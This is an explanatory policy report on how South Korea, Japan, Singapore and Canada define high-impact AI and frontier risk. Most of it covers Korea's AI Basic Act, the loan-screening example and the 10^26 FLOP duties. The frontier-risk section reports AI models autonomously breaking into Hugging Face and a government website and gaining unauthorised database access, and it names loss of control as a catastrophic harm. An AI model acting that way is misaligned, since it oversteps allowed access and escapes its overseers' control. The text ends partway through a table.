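# How Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada define high-impact AI and treat frontier risk

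## The four jurisdictions and the kinds of rule they could choose

South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada have each spent several years deciding which artificial intelligence (AI) systems need special rules, and they have reached different answers. Korea has a statute with binding duties and fines, while Japan's statute has no penalties. Singapore publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Canada's government drafted a law with binding duties, but the bill died in a parliamentary committee. In all four countries, companies, hospitals and ministries use AI heavily, but the firms that build the most capable models have their headquarters elsewhere.

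Scholars of international relations use "middle power" for a country that ranks below the great powers but has enough economic and diplomatic weight to influence others. In AI policy, the term usually means such a country that does not host the leading developers. It fits the four jurisdictions only loosely. Japan is one of the world's largest economies. Singapore is a city-state of about six million people that qualifies through its diplomacy. It leads the working group on AI governance in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026).

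Most of the strong models that people in these countries use come from the United States or China, largely because of cost. The European Commission says in a Q&A on its AI rules that "a handful of companies" develop the most advanced general-purpose models. In early 2025 it estimated that training a model with 10^25 arithmetic operations costs tens of millions of euros; laws in California and Korea start at ten times that many operations. The chips, the data centres and the investors who fund them are also concentrated in the United States and China. Japan's Cabinet Office has complained of the gap, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Private AI investment in Japan in 2023 and 2024 was a fraction of that in the United States, China or Britain, and Stanford University's AI Index ranked the country twelfth.

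Local model builders include Naver in Korea and Cohere in Canada. But a bank in Osaka that wants the strongest model it can get will normally rent access to an American one over the internet, or it may download a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run.

That bank is a deployer, a firm that uses a model in a product or a decision. The firm that built the model is the developer. EU law makes the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider". Gao (高, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop that points AI cameras at customers to read their expressions and choose advertisements. The shop must put up a notice, whereas a company that builds a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are talking to a machine.

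The division matters more in a middle power than in California. Most deployers in a middle power are local firms with an address and a licence that can be revoked, so a regulator can reach them. But deployers have little control over a model's capabilities, and the developers who do are usually abroad.

### Three triggers for a rule

Legislators who want special rules for some AI must decide what triggers those rules. One option is a use-based rule, which depends on the field or decision in which someone uses AI. The best-known example is the EU's list of high-risk uses, which includes CV-sorting software for recruitment and credit scoring that can deny a person a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. If people used the same language model to rank job applicants and to write wedding speeches, the duties would apply only to the ranking.

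Use-based rules suit harms to identifiable people, such as a rejected applicant. However, somebody has to list the regulated uses in advance, and a general-purpose system doesn't fit a single field on that list because its maker designs it for many purposes, including ones nobody has foreseen.

Compute-based rules apply regardless of field. They depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). California's law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation.

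Compute thresholds are attractive for practical reasons. California's legislators told a state agency to review the definition every year and to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A compute threshold meets the first test well and the second tolerably. But it measures danger only indirectly, and the legislators acknowledged this limit in their findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too and may need further legislation.

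A capability-based rule depends on what a model can be shown to do. Many countries have a similar rule for electric bicycles, treating one as a moped if its motor keeps helping above a set speed, regardless of battery size. An AI test might check whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a piece of software and break in through it without help. This kind of rule comes closest to measuring what worries people, but it is also the hardest to run, because somebody has to design the tests, carry them out and agree on what counts as a dangerous result, and nobody can test a model before it exists.

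In practice legislators mix the three. Under Article 51 of the EU's act, the legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes of any model above 10^25 FLOP (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). California uses compute to decide whom the law covers, then leaves each large developer to define its own capability thresholds. Korea's test for its largest models combines a compute threshold with the state of the technology and the breadth of possible harm, as Kim (김, 2026) explained for ZDNet Korea in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*.

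### Frontier risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier risk is the severe harm that its capabilities can cause. California's statute lists three such harms. A model might give expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human supervision, it might carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. A risk is "catastrophic" under the statute only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage.

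Until recently these were mostly predictions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how California should carry out its law, says they have become documented concerns. It cites models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Gao reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models, acting on their own and outside the test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Australia's government disclosed a similar case. Kim reports that OpenAI notified it in September that an AI agent had intruded into a government website. The government judged OpenAI's disclosure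 inadequate and now plans to make incident reports compulsory.

None of these accounts involves a weapon or damage close to California's threshold, but they do show the second and third harms occurring on a small scale. They also show how a use-based rule can miss frontier risk. The Hugging Face case involved no hiring decision, loan or other listed use, so a regulator using only such a list would have had no obvious reason to know about the models.

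### Soft law, and the order of events

Governments also have to decide how strictly to enforce a rule. Soft law is published guidance that a government expects companies to follow, with no legal penalties if they don't. Singapore relies on it for AI. Its 2026 guidance on agents (AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf, such as making a payment) advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data and to set checkpoints where a person must approve the next step.

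The usual argument for soft law is that it can adapt quickly. Japanese officials speak of "agile governance", the idea that rigid rules written in advance soon go out of date in a fast-moving field. The counter-argument is that voluntary effort is uneven. California's legislators found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but made publication compulsory because not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench the wrong policy and late ones may leave people exposed.

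The four countries worked through these choices at different times.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | Singapore publishes its first Model AI Governance Framework |
| June 2022 | Canada's government tables Bill C-27, which contains the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act |
| 2024 | Singapore adds a framework for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound |
| 26 December 2024 | Korea's National Assembly passes its AI act |
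| 6 January 2025 | Canada's Parliament is prorogued and Bill C-27 dies |
| 28 May 2025 | Japan's Parliament approves the AI Promotion Act |
| 22 January 2026 | Korea's act takes effect; Singapore launches its framework for AI agents |

Of the three jurisdictions that tried to legislate, Canada started first and is the only one that failed. The law firm Gowling WLG (2025) blames part of the delay on the bill's combination of AI rules with an overhaul of privacy law and a contested new tribunal. The committee was still reviewing the text clause by clause when prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session, stopped all pending bills. Gowling WLG expected any later AI legislation to be separate from privacy reform.

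Korea's act has two common English names, the AI Basic Act and the AI Framework Act. The statute left much open, including which companies each duty falls on. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that an enforcement decree (the presidential order that fills in a statute's details) and ministry guidelines have since clarified much of this, though the guidelines are not binding and may change.

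### The foreign yardsticks

Three sets of rules from outside the four countries serve as points of comparison, and their dates have moved often enough to need checking.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines a list of high-risk uses with separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which are heavier for models above the 10^25 line. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must now address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The rules on high-risk uses have been postponed until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. *AI Act* (2025), a European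 Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to the European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

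New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in March 2026 to use California's definitions almost word for word, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (New York State Senate, 2026). Registration for large developers has opened, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

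Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may soon go further. Its attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow the pace of AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). These states have an advantage that no middle power has, because many of the companies they regulate are based in the same country and some are in the same city.

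### Four positions and where they part

Canada's bill initially proposed regulating AI by its use, with binding duties for "high-impact" systems, and the government later proposed covering general-purpose systems as well. Korea adopted the use-based approach and added safety duties for the largest models, whatever their use. Japan promotes AI and asks for cooperation. Its 2025 act obliges companies only to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, and its drafters wanted Japan to become the most AI-friendly country in the world. Singapore issues guidance frameworks, offers companies testing tools, and runs an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

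Some of the disagreement is about where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from careless use, a good list of high-impact fields and diligent deployers will deal with most of it, and Singapore's advice may work nearly as well as Canada's bill would have. If it comes from what a few models can do, the list is irrelevant and the definition of a frontier model matters most. A compute threshold set in a statute may then fail to identify the right models a year or two later.

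The other disagreement is about how much power a government has over foreign developers. A Korean official can inspect a hospital in Seoul but would find it harder to get documents from a laboratory in San Francisco, and a developer that finds a small market's rules too expensive to follow can threaten to withhold its product. Japan's legislators avoided that conflict by requiring very little. Korea's applied their law to foreign companies and required the larger ones to appoint a representative in the country. A government that doubts its leverage can also try to act jointly with others, though the four would first have to agree on which systems the rules should cover.

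## Korea's first category: AI used in high-impact fields

Korea's AI Basic Act applies its fullest set of duties to "high-impact AI", meaning AI used in fields where an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty or livelihood. The category depends on how a system is used, so a simple scoring program that rejects job applicants can be high-impact, while a far more capable chatbot that plans holidays is not. Separate safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

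The Ministry of Science and ICT, which steered the bill and now enforces the act, gives two reasons for this approach. The first is protection. Its guideline on companies' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, states that Korea wants a legal basis for protecting people's safety and basic rights as the technology develops. The second is economic. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) reports that on the day the act took effect, the ministry announced it was following a principle of "minimum necessary regulation", keeping duties and sanctions low and concentrating on promoting the industry. A list of fields suits both aims because hospitals and lenders get rules while most other businesses avoid the heavier duties.

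Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who sits on the presidential AI committee, says ministry officials hinted that they mainly wanted a legal basis for industrial support and accepted the regulatory articles to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. He also thinks a law covering every industry appealed to the ministry because it expanded the ministry's authority. Park is not a neutral source, since he advised the ministry against copying the EU in 2021. But the law does look like a hurried compromise. In December 2024 the chair of the legislature's judiciary committee said that the bill should pass first and that amendments could complete it later. The National Assembly then passed it by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

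The bills used the EU's term, "high-risk AI", until a committee merged nineteen of them in November 2024. Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker and former Google employee, proposed the replacement, "high-impact AI", according to Asia Business Daily's interview *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. The new term echoes Canada's failed bill, which Park counts as a serious influence on the Korean text.

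### Eleven items and a test of seriousness

Under Article 2(4), a system is high-impact only if it operates in a listed field and could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten fields and an eleventh item that lets the government add more. The ministry's January 2026 guideline on what counts as high-impact interprets most of the fields narrowly. The right-hand column follows Park's summary of that guideline.

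| Field in Article 2(4) | What the January 2026 guideline covers |
| --- | --- |
| (a) Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| (b) Production of drinking water | Fully automated water supply |
| (c) Systems for providing and using health care | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
| (d) Development and use of medical devices, including digital ones | Devices in the highest risk class |
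| (e) Safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities | Certain nuclear facilities |
| (f) Analysis of biometric data, such as faces or fingerprints, for criminal investigation or arrest | Certain uses |
| (g) Judgements or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
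| (h) Main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems | Cars that drive themselves at level 4 or above; self-navigating ships and aircraft; trains; certain traffic and safety facilities |
| (i) Decisions by government and public institutions that affect the public, such as eligibility for a service or charges for it | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, rank or cost |
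| (j) Student assessment in early-childhood, primary and secondary education | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools |
| (k) Other fields that a presidential decree adds | None |

The ministry could have used item (k) to keep the list current, but it chose not to in the draft enforcement decree of September 2025. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min noted this in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

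The phrase "fully automated" appears in the guideline but not in the statute, and Park concludes that the guideline largely excludes uses in which a person stays involved. The enforcement decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector. Officials said in January that the rules were aimed at future risks and that few present uses other than level 4 self-driving cars would qualify as high-impact. Those cars, the only current example officials gave, are among the decree's exemptions.

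An AI system used in a listed field is not automatically high-impact. Software that plans menus for a hospital canteen, for example, threatens nobody's life or rights. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, explains how the ministry's draft guideline wants companies to judge how serious a risk is. A company considers the nature of the right at stake and how much the AI increases the risk to it, given the system's purpose, functions and setting. It may use numerical indicators but shouldn't rely on them alone. It may also weigh the system's benefits and social acceptability, which gives it some room to argue that a useful system is not high-impact.

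The act does not apply to defence and national security. A military face-recognition system can therefore fall outside it, even though face-recognition software that helps the police find a suspect can be high-impact. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2025), an international network of civil-society groups, lists this exemption among the most contested parts of the law. The government now accepts that the exemption leaves a gap in the law, and the presidential committee plans to look first at a separate statute for the field.

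### Who decides, and on what criteria

The act calls the companies and public bodies it regulates "AI business operators". Article 33 requires them to review in advance whether the AI they provide is high-impact. An operator that is unsure may ask the science minister to confirm. The minister must answer and may set up a specialised committee for advice. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the ministry's September 2025 drafts included a form for these requests, and courts would make the final decision in a dispute.

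For criteria, the operator looks first to the statute's list and then to the enforcement decree. Under the draft decree, the ministry was to consider how widely people use the system, how severe and frequent the risks to fundamental rights are, and the characteristics of the field, according to Lee (2026) in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Below the decree, the guideline gives examples for each sector. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a checklist for businesses, adds that the company should record how people use the AI's output in a real decision, because the sector alone doesn't determine whether a system is high-impact.

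The guideline is the easiest of these to use, but it has the least legal force because it does not bind the courts. A company that treats its AI as outside the category based on the words "fully automated" in the guideline is relying on wording that a judge could ignore. The ministry issued the guideline on 22 January 2026 and adopted a revision on 29 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

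Another weakness of Article 33 is that an operator that decides its system is not high-impact does not have to tell anyone. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the breaches that can lead to an order or a fine, and failing to carry out the review is not among them. The ministry can act only if it learns of a suspected breach of the duties that come with high-impact classification, for example through a complaint.

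### The duties, binding and otherwise

Once a system is high-impact, three articles apply to its operator, with different force.

Article 31 requires operators to notify users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact AI, and the ministry can fine those that don't. Under the decree, a line on the packaging, in the contract terms, in the manual or on the screen is enough, as is a notice in a shop.

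Article 34 is also binding, and it contains most of the work. The operator must:

- draw up and run a risk management plan;
- prepare a plan for explaining the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as this is technically feasible;
- draw up and run a plan for protecting users;
- assign people to manage and oversee the AI;
- keep documents that show what it did.

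The presidential committee can add further measures. If an operator doesn't comply, the minister can order it to stop or correct the breach, and it faces a fine only if it ignores the order. The minister publishes the detailed measures but only "may recommend" that operators follow them. An operator that has taken equivalent measures as the decree allows is deemed to have complied with Article 34.

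Under the September 2025 drafts, operators would keep their records for five years and post the main points of their plans on a website, with the name and contact details of a responsible manager. They would also need ways to interrupt the system and return it to an earlier version, and they would train staff on its limits. Under the January 2026 guideline, the developer prepares the grounds for the AI's outputs and an outline of the training data, and the company that supplies the product explains them to users.

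Article 35 states only that an operator "shall endeavor" to assess in advance how a high-impact product will affect people's fundamental rights. The ministry's manual, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), keeps this wording, and an operator that skips the assessment faces no order or fine. The incentive comes from public purchasing, where government bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. An amendment passed in December 2025 strengthened the protection of vulnerable groups in these assessments.

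Park considers Article 35 the only regulatory duty in the act that protects "affected persons", the people subject to an AI decision. Articles 31 and 34 protect "users", whom the act defines as those who receive an AI product or service. DLA Piper notes that Article 3(2) also gives affected people a right to request a clear explanation of an AI output where that is technically and reasonably feasible. But DLA Piper's list of punishable breaches does not include refusing to explain, so a person who invokes this right has little leverage.

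### A bank that screens loan applicants

Suppose a bank in Seoul builds its own AI to screen personal loan applicants. The software scores each applicant on income, debts and repayment history, and the bank uses the score to decide whether to lend.

Item (g) lists loan assessment, so the field is easy to identify. The seriousness test is nearly as easy to apply, because a refusal can stop someone from paying a deposit on a flat or keeping a shop open. The guideline covers only certain types of loan review, and only where AI significantly affects the outcome, but an application decided by an AI score alone appears to be a clear case.

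If the bank is an operator, it must notify applicants before they use the service, and a sentence on the application screen would be enough. Its risk plan would have to deal with foreseeable errors, such as low scores for young people with short credit histories. It would need to be able to explain the main criteria behind a refusal, such as the ratio of debt to income, and outline the data behind the model. Someone at the bank would have authority to halt the system if refusals suddenly doubled, and the bank would keep records of these measures. Before launch, it would also have to try to assess the system's effect on applicants' rights.

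It is much less clear whether the bank is an operator at all. Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised the problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026. The act defines operators by what they "provide", and the bank provides loans, using the AI only internally. It could therefore argue that it neither develops and provides AI nor uses another firm's AI to provide an AI product. On that argument it owes applicants no notice, and Kang argued that people who don't know a machine assessed them cannot contest the result or ask for redress.

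Kang asked for a clearer text so that nobody could read it as exempting internal AI. But the ministry's guideline comes close to that reading. Park reports that it excludes from the second kind of operator any firm that uses AI internally to develop products or services for its own business, and any firm that supplies only the results of AI. A firm that uses AI to make loan decisions could fit either description.

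The applicant seems little better protected if the bank buys its software. Park describes a similar case in hiring, in which one company develops a tool, a startup resells it and an employer uses it on job applicants. Under the EU's act, the employer has duties to the applicants. Under the ministry's reading of Korea's act, the developer and the reseller have duties to the employer, who counts as the user needing protection, and the job applicants fall outside the scheme. By the same reading, a company that supplies software to a bank must protect the bank.

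Park thinks a court could reject this reading, because the words "by use of" in the definition more naturally describe a deployer. The definition would then cover a bank that buys its AI. It might still not cover the bank in Kang's example, which uses only AI it builds itself, and this is presumably why she chose that bank.

A loan officer may read the AI's score and then sign the refusal. Kang thinks the signature does not settle the classification, because somebody still has to find out how much the score influenced the result, and she wants clearer criteria for doing so. The guideline's words "significantly affected" leave room to treat an officer who overrules the score every week differently from one who has never overruled it, though the bank's records would list both as human reviewers. In hiring, the guideline counts AI as high-impact only when the decision is fully automated, so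 an employer can more easily avoid the category by having someone approve each result.

Human involvement can also limit the protection that privacy law gives. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a decision or demand an explanation if it significantly affects their rights or duties, as the law firm Hwawoo described in *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고* (2024). The right applies only to decisions made by a completely automated system. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) likewise describes a right to human review and specifically mentions credit evaluations that companies carry out entirely by computer. A loan applicant may therefore lose the privacy right because a loan officer took part, even if the officer merely followed the score. The bank may also owe the applicant nothing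 under the AI Basic Act because it never provided any AI.

The Financial Services Commission (FSC) supervises banks and scheduled AI guidelines for the sector to take effect on 22 June 2026, along with a risk management framework and a helpdesk, according to an FSC announcement (2026). The gap is therefore less alarming for a large bank than for an employer that screens job applicants with its own tool and has no such supervisor.

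### Too vague for firms, too thin for the people affected

Companies complain mostly about uncertainty. Kang listed setting insurance premiums, automated share trading, and personnel decisions other than hiring as uses that a careful firm could not confidently classify. All three can greatly affect an individual. Item (g) names none of them, but its wording ("such as") suggests that hiring and loans are only examples. Kang asked for a text that lets firms predict whether a use is high-impact, not for all of these uses to be included. She reported that some people are considering a separate "medium-risk" group for services that may harm consumers without being high-impact.

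*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that broad definitions and blunt triggers misdirect oversight. It asks the National Assembly to narrow the term "AI system" to systems that create new governance problems. Small firms also object that the act applies to them as it does to large ones. Lee cites a December 2025 survey by the industry group Startup Alliance in which 98% of 101 local AI startups did not feel ready to comply. The survey is better evidence of poor preparation than of a bad definition, and the startups answered before the ministry had issued its final guidelines. Still, a startup with no lawyer would struggle to judge what "significant" means.

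Developers object to how the ministry divided the duties. Park shows that when the ministry excluded deployers from the class of operators, their duties fell on developers and resellers. Developers must therefore monitor a system in real time, carry out regular checks and collect feedback at sites they may never see. If anyone can download a model, its developer may not know who the customers are. Resellers, often startups, must try to assess the rights impact of uses they can only guess at.

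Civil-society groups say the category protects too few people and does too little for them. The APC report objects to its narrow scope, the absence of any banned uses and the weak remedies for people harmed by AI decisions. Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would create loopholes. Min concludes that the ministry kept the list to the minimum and exempted most firms that use AI without building it from the act's duties. Even Lee Hae-min, who gave the category its name, argued before the act passed that affected people need protection as well as users. Park's complaint is the most damaging because it comes from a critic who wants lighter rules. Park says that, as the ministry reads the act, it protects hospitals, employers and railway companies, while patients, job applicants and passengers depend on other laws.

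The ministry tells the firms that it has kept obligations to a minimum, that few systems qualify today, and that it will hold off on fines and most investigations for at least a year. Its answer to the civic groups is less direct. Its duty guideline recommends that operators design their user protection with affected people in mind when the AI does not directly affect users. Park objects that the statute gives no basis for some of this. The recommendation is legally weak, but it suggests that officials know "user" is the wrong word.

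These criticisms are compatible because the statute is broad enough to worry an insurer, even though the guideline is narrow enough to leave out a bank. Firms cannot rely on the guideline for certainty, and the statute's breadth helps a rejected applicant only if a court enforces the statute. Leaving out banks is the worse defect, because loan screening is one of only two examples that legislators named in item (g).

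### The amendments

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the act, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn [안], 2026). The bill that would most widen the high-impact category comes from Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party and her co-sponsors. It would add AI that significantly influences decisions on job placement, task allocation and personnel management, for employees and others who provide labour. Supporters argue that employers now use AI well beyond recruitment, and that it can subject workers to excessive control and threaten their job security.

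Jeon's bill would settle one of Kang's doubts, the one about personnel decisions after hiring, but it would not by itself bind the employer. A delivery company that writes its own software to assign shifts could make the same argument as the bank, that it provides deliveries and no AI. Legislators would also have to change the definition of an operator to reach that company.

Another bill would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, whatever field they are used in. Other bills would add children and teenagers to the groups the act treats as vulnerable to AI, or require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance.

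In its own plan, finalised in February 2026, the presidential committee tells the ministry to replace "user" with "affected person" as the party the rules protect, and to divide duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. It also tells the ministry to state explicitly that general-purpose models fall outside the high-impact category, a point the January guidelines left unclear. If that happens, an American laboratory whose model is built into a Korean loan system would have no duties under the high-impact rules, and the training-compute rule would be the only Korean rule aimed specifically at the model's general capabilities.

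Drafting has been slow. The ministry convened a study group of about 50 people at the end of March, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. ZDNet Korea reported that a smaller working group began turning the discussions into draft articles in September. Where opinions are sharply divided, the agency running the group is considering writing two or more versions of an article instead of one. The ministry planned to propose its changes in the last quarter of 2026, after consulting other agencies.

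On 6 November the presidential committee adopted a rule that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws, or their subordinate regulations, before proposing new statutes, with defence and security as the main exception. Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) explains in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the committee did so because members of the current National Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous assembly's four years. The committee also wants rules for companies to clarify existing standards rather than multiply duties. It allows for fast legislation if AI misuse starts to endanger lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate.

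That instruction favours Kang's request over Jeon's bill, which openly adds to the list. But clarifying and adding can be hard to tell apart. A sentence stating that a lender is an operator when it screens applicants with its own AI would be a clarification to lawyers who already assumed this, but it would create new duties for a bank that has relied on the January guideline.

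## Korea's second category: models trained with very large amounts of computing

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires a company that trains a large enough model to look for the model's dangers and report to the science minister, whatever people use the model for. English summaries usually call this category "high-performance AI".

One reason for separate duties is that a single model goes into many products, and a hospital or bank that builds on it usually can't see or repair a flaw that arose in training. Kim Dong-won (김) gives this as the EU's reason for making developers manage risk from the development stage. Another reason is that some harms occur outside the listed fields, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

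Korean officials called Korea's safety duties for frontier models a world first, as Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the EU's duties, which have applied since August 2025, or with California's, which started three weeks before Korea's. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, more modestly described the approach as the most basic level of global consensus.

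The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants to speed up research and industry while keeping effective controls on risks. In Park Jong-jin's (박, 2026) *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, Bae argues that a leading country moderating its pace is very different from a country that is catching up slowing itself down. A rule that covers only the very largest models suits that view, because most Korean companies will never train a model near that size.

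### Three conditions, all of them required

The enforcement decree limits Article 32 to AI that meets three conditions at once:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
- its maker built it, and runs it, with the most advanced AI technology;
- it poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

Only the compute condition contains a number. "Most advanced" is relative, so a model could leave the category without changing if better models appeared. The harm condition requires a judgement about what might happen, and the decree gives no test for it.

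Article 32 applies only to models that meet all three conditions. A weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would probably fail the harm condition. Article 32 would also not apply to a model trained with half the threshold amount of computing, even if it could hack into banks. This exclusion matters a lot if training compute turns out to be a poor sign of danger.

The ministry has published a non-binding safety guideline and drafted a binding notice on how to carry out Article 32, both of which rank below the decree. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, the date of *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) by BSA, a software industry lobby whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the working group on amending the act had finished, because companies might otherwise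 prepare for duties that soon change. No final version is public.

### How much computing 10^26 operations is

The threshold is a total, not a speed. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips and each sustains 10^15 operations a second throughout training:

50,000 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^19) = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days

If the chips sustained half that speed, the run would take about 46 days. With 2,000 chips at full speed, it would take about 19 months. The same 50,000 chips at full speed would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over two days.

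Under the ministry's September 2025 drafts, developers could estimate the total theoretically, statistically or from hardware logs, according to Baker Botts. For a language model, the usual theoretical estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Hardware logs could give a different figure for the same training run, so the choice of method might decide whether the law applies to a model near the threshold.

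The draft notice counts any computation related to training, including data processing beforehand and fine-tuning afterwards. Developers may leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the model's capabilities. An abandoned training run could presumably be left out, but BSA objects that the notice doesn't define "substantial contribution". This matters because a developer just above the threshold would have an incentive to decide that some of its experiments contributed too little to count.

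### Models built on other models

The draft notice also covers companies that build on a model developed by someone else. If an operator "substantially modifies" an AI and the AI then meets the three conditions for the first time, the operator takes on all the duties in Article 32.

A company in Seoul might download an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and use another 2.5 × 10^25 for further training, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. If the other two conditions hold, the company must assess risks across the model's whole life, including the original training, which it did not carry out. The original developer has no obligations under this category because it stayed below the threshold.

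BSA objects that the modifying company would carry the whole burden despite having the least information, since downloading a model doesn't give it the training data or the original developer's test results. It wants the company to be responsible only for the risks of its own changes. BSA is right about the information, but under its proposal nobody in the Seoul example would have to assess the dangers already present in the original model, although those dangers are part of a system above the threshold.

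Under the ministry's guideline, changes other than added compute may also pass responsibility downstream. Eichen lists five: altering at least a third of the parameters, fine-tuning that changes the model's scope or risks, changing its architecture, combining it with a high-impact AI, and widening the setting in which people use it. A startup that builds a medical product on a foreign frontier model could therefore inherit duties for the model as well as the product. BSA asks the ministry to confirm that Article 32 applies to models and not to the systems that companies build around them, which would partly protect the startup.

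### What a developer has to do

The statute requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks over the AI's life cycle, to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the minister. The guideline, as Eichen describes it, calls for more than the statute's wording, which a single consultant's report could satisfy.

To identify risks, a developer draws on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It records these risks and updates the record every quarter. The assessment then considers how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is. The assessors must come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. They can still be employees, so the guideline doesn't require an outside audit.

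The developer's plan to reduce a risk needs approval, at a higher level for more serious risks, and the assessors then repeat their work to see whether the plan helped. For example, if a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, senior managers might approve a plan to train it to refuse, and the assessors would then try again to extract the advice. The guideline sets no level of remaining risk at which the developer must withhold the model.

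To handle incidents, the developer needs written criteria, constant monitoring and a dedicated team that can call on outside experts. The scheme's deadlines are its most specific requirements.

| What the developer sends to the ministry | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Documents on its risk management and incident system | Three months after determining that the AI meets the conditions |
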